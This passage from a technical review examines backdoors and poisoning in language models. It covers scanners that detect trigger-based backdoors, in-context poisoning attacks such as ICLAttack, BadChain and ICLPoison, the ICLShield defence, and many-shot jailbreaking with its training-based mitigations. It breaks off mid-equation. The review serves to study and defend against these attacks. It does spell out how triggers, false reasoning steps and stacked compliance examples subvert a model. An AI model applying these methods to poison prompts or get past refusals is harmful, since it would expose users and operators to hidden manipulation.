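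BAIT, an older scanner, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the attacker's text once it has the first token, even without the trigger. It therefore tries every token in the vocabulary and looks for one that leads to the same continuation under many different prompts. This search can't work in the same way on Kandpal and colleagues' backdoors, because a one-word label such as "negative" has no continuation. BAIT also failed to detect the *MetaBackdoor* models, whose trigger is the length of the input.

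Some methods need neither the trigger nor the attacker's text, because they test how easily the model acquires another backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) starts training the suspect model on a new, artificial backdoor and compares its initial error with that of a clean model. A lower error suggests that the suspect model has learned something similar before, but many users have no clean model for the comparison. ICLScan avoids training by planting its artificial backdoor through demonstrations in the prompt. But in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, it worked only when they specified the hidden behaviour, and even then it detected only a third of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and none of those based on a small Qwen model.

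In the largest of these tests, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender knows what kind of behaviour to look for, such as a failure to refuse harmful requests. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for the trigger never found it. The strings they produced made the model misbehave, but they were general jailbreaks. A simpler method inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. It succeeded wherever the backdoor itself worked well.

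However, Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the list. A defender could cover every one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but 32,000 tokens make more than a billion two-token sequences. Even the list of 24,000 requires 3.6 million answers for each behaviour. Each model in their study had one attack objective, and the prompts already matched it, so the method only had to find the right word and not the right task.

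### How many tasks does a tester have to try?

Suppose a model can perform 20 tasks, one of them has a backdoor, and a tester tries five at random. Even a tester who knows the trigger has only a 5 in 20, or 25%, chance of trying the right task. If the backdoor affects $k$ of $N$ tasks and the tester tries $m$, the chance of trying at least one affected task is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{m}\bigg/\binom{N}{m}.$$

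A backdoor is easier to find when it affects more tasks. Abad and colleagues' segmentation backdoor also ruined depth estimation and single-object segmentation. If three of the 20 tasks are affected, a user who tests five at random has a 60% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the user must test 12 tasks if three are affected and 19 if only one is. An attacker who trains on counterexamples to confine the backdoor to one task therefore also makes it harder to find.

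These odds apply to someone who has to vouch for the whole model, such as the operator of a public model library. A company that uses the model only to sort film reviews can test that one task and ignore the other 19.

The odds are worse if the tester doesn't know the trigger. If a list of candidate strings has an even chance of including it, a 25% chance falls to 12.5%. Skilled questioning doesn't fully make up for this. Draganov and colleagues gave models a hidden preference, then had automated auditors question them. The auditors sometimes noticed the tampering, but they did worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

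### Checking inputs as they arrive

Monitoring each input during normal use doesn't require guessing the task, because the user's prompt supplies it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes monitors that used the internal activity of sleeper-agent models to distinguish almost perfectly between inputs that were about to cause bad behaviour and ordinary ones. Some of these monitors were trained on generic examples that did not contain the trigger.

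*LoRAScan* looks for spikes of activity in the weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds. The backdoors it was tested on made models refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or give negative answers. It rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered inputs and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. At that rate, a service with 10,000 clean requests a day would wrongly reject about 340 of them.

A monitor can still fail if it changes the conditions that activate the backdoor. STRIP alters the input in several ways and checks whether the output stays suspiciously predictable. In the *MetaBackdoor* tests, STRIP exposed the length-triggered backdoor only when the altered inputs were long enough to activate it. To detect a task-specific backdoor, STRIP would have to keep the task recognisable in the altered inputs.

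Detecting a trigger inside the model doesn't necessarily reveal how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which known triggers caused a switch from English to French or German. Some patterns of internal activity identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing the patterns that did control it could stop the model from changing language.

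## Can poisoned examples alone mislead an untampered model?

The backdoors described so far came from training, but an attacker who can write the demonstrations may not need to tamper with training. On older language models, a few demonstrations with correct labels could make a trigger work more than 90% of the time. The same demonstrations had almost no effect on GPT-4o, but GPT-4 almost always followed demonstrations that contained a false reasoning step.

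### A trigger learned from correct examples

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, describe an attack called ICLAttack. The attacker writes about a dozen demonstrations and adds the same neutral sentence to the end of some of the negative ones. Every label stays correct. A shortened version looks like this:

| Text | Added sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
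| Praise for a cake | No | Positive (correct) |
| Complaint about a hotel's staff | Yes | Negative (correct) |
| Complaint about a room | No | Negative (correct) |
| Query: praise for a film | Yes | Negative (the model's mistake) |

In the demonstrations, the sentence appears only in negative reviews, so the model treats it as a sign of a negative review. For the attack to work, someone also has to put the sentence in the query.

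In a second version, the attacker keeps the reviews unchanged and alters the fixed wording between review and label in some of the negative demonstrations, for instance from "It was" to "This sentence was". The attacker then uses the altered wording for the query. The user's own text needs no trigger, and the attack affects every query in that format.

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 models, with 1.3 to 180 billion weights, on judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and recognising offensive messages. Each prompt had 10 or 12 demonstrations, four to six of them poisoned. On film reviews, the changed wording succeeded every time with OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, and lowered its clean accuracy only from 92.04% to 90.17%. The added sentence succeeded 93.18% of the time. With the largest model, Falcon-180B, the two versions succeeded 80.76% and 86.58% of the time, respectively. Zhao and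 colleagues report an average success rate of 95.0% for the OPT models, but the individual figures for the five models they tested on all three tasks average 96.4%.

The attack's success depends heavily on where the sentence appears. With OPT-6.7B, the attack succeeded 99.78% of the time when the sentence was at the end of the text, 36.19% when it was at the start and 19.80% when its position was random. A nonsense word at the end succeeded less often than the sentence on all five OPT models, with rates between 23% and 85%. These models seem to give most weight to whatever comes just before the label.

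### Could a preference for one label explain the results?

Two checks on the film reviews suggest that the attacked models were not simply calling every review negative, which would also produce an attack success rate of 100%. First, the attacked OPT models were about 90% accurate on clean reviews. About half of those reviews are positive, so a model that always answered "negative" would be only about 50% accurate. Second, when Zhao and colleagues put the sentence in the query but left the demonstrations clean, the three smallest OPT models called positive reviews negative only 0.99% to 2.64% of the time, so the sentence does not sound negative in itself.

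There is no such second check for the changed wording, which may push a model towards "negative" even after clean demonstrations. A single poisoned demonstration already gave this version a success rate above 80%, which could mean that the models learn the pattern quickly or that the wording has an effect of its own.

The results on offensive messages are much weaker evidence. The attacker wanted the model to answer "not offensive", and the published percentages fit a test set of 858 messages, 239 of them offensive. A model that always answered "not offensive" would be right about the other 619, or 72.14%, and would have an attack success rate of 100% without any attack. OPT-1.3B's accuracy was exactly 72.14% before the attack, and most other OPT models scored only about a percentage point higher. The many perfect success rates on this task may therefore show little more than that the models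 tend to give the most common answer.

The news-topic task doesn't have this problem. The lowest accuracy of any attacked OPT model on this task was 68%. If the four topics are equally common, a model with that accuracy could mislabel at most 43% of examples from the other three topics as "World", the attacker's chosen label. But the attack succeeded at least 82% of the time. Excluding the offensive messages, the average success rate for the OPT models is 94.6%, so the main finding still holds.

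Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) had already found the same weakness in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. They put a trigger in correctly labelled demonstrations of one class and added it to test examples of the other. With four demonstrations and a sentence as the trigger, OPT-13B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 96.03% to 62.31%. Putting the trigger only in the demonstrations or only in the test examples changed accuracy by less than 5 points, so the damage came from the combination. In a test with eight demonstrations, putting the trigger in one did more harm than putting it in four.

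### Newer models

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, repeated ICLAttack on a wider range of models while testing a defence. Their results without the defence show how much the attack depends on the model:

| Model | Attack success on film reviews | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 99.8% | 91.3% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 47.6% | 94.7% |
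| GPT-3.5 | 6.9% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 98.4% |

If the two classes are equally common, ordinary mistakes alone could produce an attack success rate of up to 9.3% for GPT-3.5, more than the 6.9% measured. For GPT-4o they could produce at most 3.3%, so the attack probably had a small effect. On news topics, the attack success rates were 5.6% for GPT-3.5 and 11.8% for GPT-4o, and ordinary mistakes could account for both rates.

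Even on older models, the attack was less reliable than first reported. Zhao and colleagues reported a 97.91% success rate on film reviews for GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion weights, but Ren and colleagues measured 33.66%. For GPT-J on news topics, the two figures are 94.35% and 26.28%. The choice of demonstrations, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge affects the attack, may explain the difference.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so none of these results comes from a current-generation model. Zhao and colleagues report 92.67% success with GPT-4 on a summarising task, but in that test they added biased instructions and changed the labels, so the result is not evidence about correctly labelled examples.

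One plausible reason better models resist is that they can predict correct labels without a second rule. A model that can recognize a review as a complaint can already predict its label, so the added sentence doesn't help. A weaker model classifies sentiment with less certainty, so it gains more from any other clue. If this is right, an attacker who wants to mislead a strong model has to use demonstrations whose labels the ordinary task can't explain.

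### False steps in the reasoning

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used demonstrations of that kind. The attack targets prompts whose demonstrations show the reasoning as well as the answer. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the demonstration questions, inserts one extra step at the end of their reasoning and changes the answers to match. In arithmetic problems, the extra step multiplied the correct result by 2.1. When a later question contains the trigger, the model solves the problem, adds the same step and gives the inflated answer.

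Averaged over six sets of reasoning problems, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on Google's PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4, which was also the best at solving the problems without an attack. A response counted as a success if it included the false step, even if the final number wasn't the one the attacker wanted. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one version of the attack made GPT-4 add the step 82.4% of the time but reach the attacker's answer only 47.1% of the time. This is partly because GPT-4 often gets such problems wrong anyway.

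The attack depends on the extra step. When Xiang and colleagues changed the answers without adding a step, the attack never succeeded more than 18.3% of the time. When they asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant, it usually described the phrase as an instruction to multiply the result by 2.1 after the full attack, but as having no significant role after demonstrations with only the answers changed. The written step gives the model a rule to apply, whereas an unexplained wrong number could have come from many rules or from a mistake. Syros and colleagues similarly found that backdoors planted by training rarely carried over to new code repositories without written reasoning about the trigger.

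Shuffling the reasoning steps in each demonstration lowered the attack's success rate on school arithmetic problems from 97.0% to 37.7%, but also lowered GPT-4's normal accuracy from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words in the reasoning almost eliminated the attack but lowered normal accuracy to 53.5%. Checking the demonstrations is a simpler protection, because anyone who works through the arithmetic will notice the multiplication.

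### Damage without a trigger

An attacker may only want the model to perform badly. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack, ICLPoison, in which the labels again stay correct and the queries need no trigger. The attacker makes up to five small changes to the text of each demonstration, such as swapping a word for a synonym. A program chooses the changes by measuring how far they shift a language model's internal representation of the task. The attacker can run this program on an open model without knowing the victim's model, queries or prompt format.

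When every available demonstration was poisoned with synonyms, Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.6% to 18.5%. Random labels lowered it only to 82.1%. Poisoning 10% of the pool reduced accuracy by more than 7 points, and poisoning 20% reduced it by about 15. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost roughly 10 points on average when He and colleagues attacked them with changes computed on Llama 2.

The 18.5% accuracy is puzzling. A model guessing between two classes should be right about half the time, unless some of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". He et al. don't report whether the model's errors were the opposite label or invalid answers.

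Rewriting the demonstrations with GPT-4 raised Llama 2's accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% when the attacker had added meaningless tokens to the end of each text. When the attacker had replaced words with synonyms, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 52.1%, because the rewritten text kept much of the altered wording's meaning.

The three attacks ask different things of the attacker:

| | ICLAttack | BadChain | ICLPoison |
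|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A chosen label | A chosen change to the answer | More mistakes |
| Labels or answers in the demonstrations | Correct | False | Correct |
| Trigger in the query | Sentence or format | Symbol or phrase | None |
| Result on the strongest model tested | 7.2% success (GPT-4o, film reviews) | 97.0% success (GPT-4) | About 10 points of accuracy lost (GPT-4) |

### Why not just tell the model to make a mistake?

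Anyone who controls the demonstrations may also control the instructions. They could simply write, "If a review contains this sentence, answer 'negative'", and would not need poisoned examples. This objection applies directly to ICLAttack and BadChain, which both assume an attacker who can edit the whole prompt.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on film reviews. On GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights, a malicious instruction worked 42.13% of the time, compared with 96.81% for the sentence added to the demonstrations. On the larger GPT-J, the gap was much smaller, 92.80% against 98.35%. These models were poor at following instructions, and developers have since trained models specifically to do so, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach would work better today. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that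 examples can override an instruction. When they told language models how biased a coin was and then showed them a series of flips, the flips influenced the models' predictions more than the stated bias did.

The better reply is that a reviewer who compares each text with its label finds no mistakes in ICLAttack's demonstrations, while a malicious instruction is obvious to anyone who reads it. But this protects the attacker only if the reviewer checks only the labels. When ICLAttack adds a sentence, four to six of about a dozen demonstrations end in the same words, which a careful reader or a simple search for repeated text would find. Its changes to the prompt's wording are harder to spot because prompts often vary in small ways. ICLPoison's synonyms are even harder to spot because each one is different.

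The objection also loses force when the attacker controls only some of the examples. A company may write its own instructions but draw demonstrations from a collection to which other people contribute. A contributor can't add an instruction to the prompt, and a label that is obviously false may not get past the company's checks. He and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind. Zhao and colleagues instead imagine a spam filter whose demonstrations an attacker has altered. Spammers who know the secret sentence could add it to their messages, while other users would see a filter that works normally. (A later section covers the ways in which outsiders can write into a prompt.)

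### Learning from examples as guessing a hidden task

Ren and colleagues' defence, ICLShield, rests on a theory of why demonstrations work. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues start from the text that language models learn from. A biography, for example, often gives a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the first few sentences that it is reading a biography. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model can make the same inference and answer "Polish".

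In this account, the model never learns a new task from the prompt. It works out which of the tasks it already knows best fits the demonstrations. If $\theta$ stands for a possible task, $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $y$ for an answer, then

$$p(y \mid S, x) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \theta, x)\; p(\theta \mid S, x).$$

The prediction combines the answers from all possible tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the prompt. Xie and colleagues write this as an integral because they allow a continuous range of tasks. Every demonstration changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If each demonstration is half as likely under a wrong task as under the right one, ten demonstrations cut the odds of the wrong task by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

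Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the predictions become as accurate as possible as the number of demonstrations grows. One assumption is that the right task is among those in the training data. They tested this with small models trained on artificial text from five hidden tasks. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but the models failed on tasks outside those five. The models also failed to learn from demonstrations when the training text came from only one task.

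Evidence from ordinary language models broadly supports the idea that they perform Bayesian inference. Gupta and colleagues found that models revised their predictions about coin flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most errors came from poor starting assumptions. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 to 9 billion weights up to 128 examples of an unusual personality, such as a psychopathic one. A formula that combined starting odds with evidence from the examples predicted the models' behaviour with a correlation of 0.98 on data left out of the fitting. However, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) still treats whether language models perform Bayesian inference as an open question.

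### A formula for attack success

Ren and colleagues apply the theory to poisoned demonstrations by assuming that the model considers just two tasks. Under the real task, $\theta_1$, it gives the correct answer. Under the attack task, $\theta_2$, it gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. They conclude that the probability of a successful attack is at most

$$\frac{1}{R+1}, \qquad R = \frac{P(\theta_1 \mid S)}{P(\theta_2 \mid S)}.$$

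$R$ is the odds in favour of the real task after the model has read the demonstrations. With $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean demonstrations,

$$R \;\propto\; \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} \times a^m \times b^n.$$

The first factor is the odds before any demonstrations. The ratio $a$ is the probability of a poisoned demonstration's label under the real task divided by its probability under the attack task, and $b$ is the same ratio for a clean demonstration. Poisoned demonstrations lower $R$ if $a$ is below 1, and clean ones raise it if $b$ is above 1.

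Suppose that the starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the real task, that $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 1.25, and that the proportionality is an equality. With two poisoned and four clean demonstrations,

$$R = 9 \times 0.2^2 \times 1.25^4 = 0.88, \qquad \frac{1}{R+1} = 0.53.$$

Four more clean demonstrations raise $R$ to 2.15 and lower the limit to 0.32. Other combinations show how unequal the two kinds of demonstration are:

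| Poisoned | Clean | $R$ | Limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 21.97 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.15 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 12 | 5.24 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

With these numbers, a defender needs just over seven clean demonstrations to cancel one poisoned one.

### Where the formula breaks down

Ren and colleagues derive the limit by assuming that the real task gives the true label probability 1 and any false label probability 0. If the attacker mislabels even one demonstration, $a$ and $R$ are both 0 and the limit is 1, however many clean demonstrations the defender adds.

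ICLAttack's correct labels cause the opposite problem. A negative review with the added sentence has the label "negative" under both tasks, so $a$ is 1 and poisoned demonstrations don't change $R$. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose rapidly as they poisoned more demonstrations. The formula doesn't account for this because it depends only on how well each task predicts the labels. In ICLAttack, the evidence for the attack task is in the texts, where the added sentence appears only in negative reviews.

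A less strict assumption would allow the real task to produce a false label occasionally. In the worked example, $a$ is 0.2 if the real task gives the attacker's label 20% of the time and the attack task always does. But then the real task also contributes to the attack's success, which becomes

$$\frac{0.2R + 1}{R + 1} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.88 + 1}{0.88 + 1} = 0.63.$$

This is above the supposed upper bound of 0.53, so the bound fails for that example. The proof also wrongly treats the probabilities of the two tasks as independent. With only two tasks, they must add up to 1, so one falls whenever the other rises.

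BadChain's failed variant is a further difficulty. Its demonstrations had false answers and no explanatory step, which should make the attack task certain, but the attack succeeded at most 18.3% of the time. Ren and colleagues could reply that they assume this certainty only for attacks that already work well, but then the formula can't predict which attacks will work. Xie and colleagues' original theory, in which a model can only infer a task it already knows, handles this case better. The model probably doesn't already know the task "multiply by 2.1 after a certain phrase", but if it can follow written steps, it may pick up the rule when a demonstration states it.

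The formula also gives every clean demonstration the same weight. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence accumulates more slowly than that, in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$ for $N$ examples, where $\alpha$ is a number fitted to the data. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, it would take four times as many examples to double the evidence. A defender who relied on the formula could therefore add too few. (The same slowing matters for many-shot jailbreaks, the subject of the next section.)

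Only the general idea that clean and poisoned demonstrations compete survives. Ren and colleagues give little direct evidence for two separate tasks. They showed that OPT-1.3B produced similar outputs from poisoned demonstrations and from a written statement of the attacker's rule, but a model could do this without weighing two tasks. The similarity also supports the earlier objection that an attacker with full control could just write the rule down.

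### Adding clean examples as a defence

ICLShield adds clean demonstrations to a prompt that may contain poisoned ones. The defender picks half of the clean demonstrations for their similarity to the existing ones, hoping they will resemble the unknown trigger, and the other half because the model is already confident of their correct labels. In tests on one small model, adding six demonstrations gave most of the benefit. Randomly chosen clean demonstrations also helped, but less.

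Across the main tests, the defence lowered attack success by 29.14 points on average. Two older methods, which delete out-of-place words or translate the text into another language and back, lowered it by only about 3 points each. The average conceals large differences:

| Model and task | Success without defence | Success with ICLShield | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with ICLShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
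| OPT-6.7B, film reviews | 99.8% | 30.4% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| OPT-66B, film reviews | 100% | 76.4% | 87.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3, film reviews | 47.6% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), news topics | 94.8% | 15.2% | 69.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion), news topics | 20.4% | 9.3% | 69.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, film reviews | 7.2% | 3.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

With the defence, the attack still succeeded three times in four on OPT-66B, and the model lost 19 points of accuracy. On GPT-NeoX, the defence lowered accuracy by 17 points, although the attack seldom worked even without it. Against BadChain on school arithmetic problems, the defence lowered the share of responses with the false step from 86.3% to 14.9% for Llama 2, but only from 98.3% to 64.3% for Llama 3.

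Zhao and colleagues had also tried adding clean demonstrations, using the method that Mo and colleagues designed for backdoors in the weights. On film reviews, it only lowered the average success rate of the added-sentence attack on five OPT models from 94.25% to 83.67%. This result and ICLShield's better ones suggest that the choice of demonstrations matters as well as their number.

Both methods require examples that the defender trusts. A defender who has them could instead discard the suspect demonstrations and use only the trusted ones, which would remove the poison completely. Ren and colleagues don't compare ICLShield with this simpler option. Their defence makes most sense where the existing demonstrations contain something the trusted ones lack, such as worked reasoning, or where someone else supplies the prompt and the defender can add to it but not edit it.

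## Why do more examples weaken a model's refusals?

Poisoned demonstrations can also lead a model to give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. A many-shot jailbreak fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and ends with a harmful request for the model to answer. In models from 2023, harmful answers became steadily more likely as the number of examples grew. But extra training largely stopped the rise in one small model, and the examples had almost no effect on one of four open-weight models tested in 2026.

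It is less clear why the number of examples matters. One theory is that the examples act as a temporary form of fine-tuning, and another is that the model copies from them. The copying theory has fewer problems, but its main evidence comes from text classification, not from refusals.

### The curve found in 2024

The longest context windows grew from roughly 4,000 tokens to 10 million in about a year, making room for hundreds of examples in one prompt. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied the effect on safety in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but the attack worked consistently with 256. On a test for malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

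While an attack is still failing, a count of harmful answers stays at zero and shows no trend. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gave to a harmful answer. This can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand before a tester sees a single harmful answer. The probability followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

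The left side is zero when a harmful answer is certain and grows as that answer becomes less likely. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls as the number of examples grows, and $K$ is the level the curve approaches. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and $\alpha$ is its steepness.

Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Take a yes-or-no question to which "yes" is the harmful answer, with $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. With 16 examples, the right side is $4 \times 16^{-0.5} = 1$, so the probability of "yes" is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. The other two columns show what happens if a developer doubles $C$ or halves $\alpha$:

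| Examples | Original curve | $C$ doubled | $\alpha$ halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| 16 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 64 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| 256 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 36.8% |

Doubling $C$ protects more than halving $\alpha$ in short prompts, but the attacker can cancel it by using four times as many examples. Halving $\alpha$ protects more in long prompts because the attacker then needs the square of the original number of examples, such as 256 instead of 16. If $\alpha$ were zero, adding examples would have no effect.

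Safety training raised the curve's starting point but did not make the curve fall more slowly as examples were added. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Both raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ about the same. Training models on the attack itself, with prompts of up to ten examples that ended in a harmless answer, also raised $C$ without reducing $\alpha$.

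"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also reports power laws in ordinary tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, where more demonstrations make correct answers more likely. This suggests that the attack works through the same mechanism as useful in-context learning. If so, removing the weakness may damage the model's ability to learn from examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from each added example, so the attack needed fewer examples. But on two ordinary tasks, a formula that assumed the same rate of learning at every model size fitted an older family of models well, so the effect of size may not be general.

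### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They managed to flatten it, which the earlier study, on which Panickssery had also worked, did not.

They combined two defences. The first removes special markers from the user's text. These markers separate the user's words from the model's, so without them an attacker has to imitate them with ordinary characters. The second is fine-tuning on about 4,000 samples. Some were many-shot attacks, with real or imitation markers, that ended in a proper response. The rest were normal conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

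The table shows the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest attacks, which contained 28 or 48 examples. The training data included attacks like those in the first and last rows but none from the sources used for the other two rows.

| Behaviour tested | No defence | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
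| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Removing the markers alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because such a small model has trouble recognising imitation markers. A larger model might recognise them better, and Anil and colleagues had found that changing the format of the dialogue did little to change the steepness of the curve.

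The fine-tuned model still learned new tasks from demonstrations as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests, but its style in long conversations got worse. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies in ordinary chats, it rated the original model's better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the imitation markers in the training data, but the length of the training prompts may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so some test attacks were longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 or 65 examples, depending on the behaviour, and tested on no more than 48. They didn't test whether the curve stays flat beyond the training lengths.

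On the first set of harmful requests, the curve became less steep but kept falling. The researchers estimate that the attack would start to work on the fine-tuned model at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the size of this model's context window, but many current models accept far longer inputs.

### Harmless examples of compliance

An example of an assistant complying with a harmful request could teach a model two things: that the assistant always complies, or that it complies with harmful requests in particular. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated these by mixing harmful examples with harmless ones, in which the assistant helpfully answers an innocent request. They compared three hypotheses:

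- Only the total number of examples matters, because the model learns a general rule to comply.
- Only the number of harmful examples matters, because the model already complies with innocent requests and learns nothing from seeing it again.
- Both numbers matter, and harmless examples may make harmful compliance either more or less likely.

The researchers tested four open-weight models on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples, and used up to 128 examples at a time. A classifier identified refusals, and the researchers counted every other response as compliance. This included vague or harmless replies, which may be one reason the models "complied" with 10% to 34% of the requests even without examples.

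To test the first hypothesis, Dai and Patel kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the harmful share from none to all. If the hypothesis were right, compliance would have stayed level, but it generally rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. In GPT-OSS-20B, it stayed low throughout. Dai and Patel reject the hypothesis for this model as well, but the evidence is weak, because they found no significant difference at any total between harmful examples and harmless ones with closely matched wording.

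They then fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted the results with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of compliance, $N_h$ the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. If $\beta_2$ is negative, harmless examples reduce compliance with harmful requests.

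| Model | Compliance with no examples | $\beta_2$ | Effect of harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | Less compliance |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | Less compliance |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | Not significant |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | Slightly more compliance |

Going from no harmless examples to 31 almost exactly halves Gemma's odds of compliance (a factor of $32^{-0.201}$), so a compliance rate of 50% would fall to 33%. For GPT-OSS-20B, the same change would raise a rate of 10.3% to only 11.4%. Even that increase may be noise, because the statistical test pooled about 42,000 results from the same 1,404 requests.

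The harmless examples in this test always came before the harmful ones, so they didn't push the harmful ones further from the query. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the model's usual role as a helpful and harmless assistant. In Llama, this effect could be stronger than that of the harmful examples. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples in random order, the model complied with 15.8% of the requests, less than half its rate with no examples.

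The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 of each kind, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, next to the query. Putting them last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. GPT-OSS-20B was equally resistant to every order. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained it to withstand many-shot attacks.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded instead, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, that context length matters more than content. But the prompts they based this on also contained a hostile instruction, so the two studies are hard to compare.

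### The role of preference training

The developers of OLMo publish copies of the model from different stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage at which harmless examples stopped having an effect. The first copy had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The second had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same request to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The finished model had also gone through reinforcement learning.

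In the first copy, harmless examples made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. The coefficient for this effect, $\beta_2$, was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples would raise the odds of compliance by 38%. After preference training, $\beta_2$ was −0.011, which isn't significantly different from zero, and after the last stage it was −0.012. The reinforcement learning did lower compliance overall.

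Supervised fine-tuning may have left refusal entangled with general helpfulness, so that a run of helpful answers weakened refusal. Preference training may have separated the two, since it contrasts good and bad responses to the same request. Dai and Patel call preference training "the critical training stage" in their abstract, but when discussing the result they say only that it "coincides" with the change. The weaker wording is safer because they studied one family of models and didn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data used with it.

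Harmful examples still raised OLMo's compliance after preference training, so the training changed only the extra compliance that harmless examples added.

### In-context learning as temporary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers weakens its refusals, and a long list of harmful examples in the prompt looks much like a fine-tuning dataset. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the resemblance is more than superficial.

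Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, and let $g_i$ be the gradient for example $i$, the direction in which a small change to the weights would make its harmful answer less likely. Fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}} = \theta - a\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,$$
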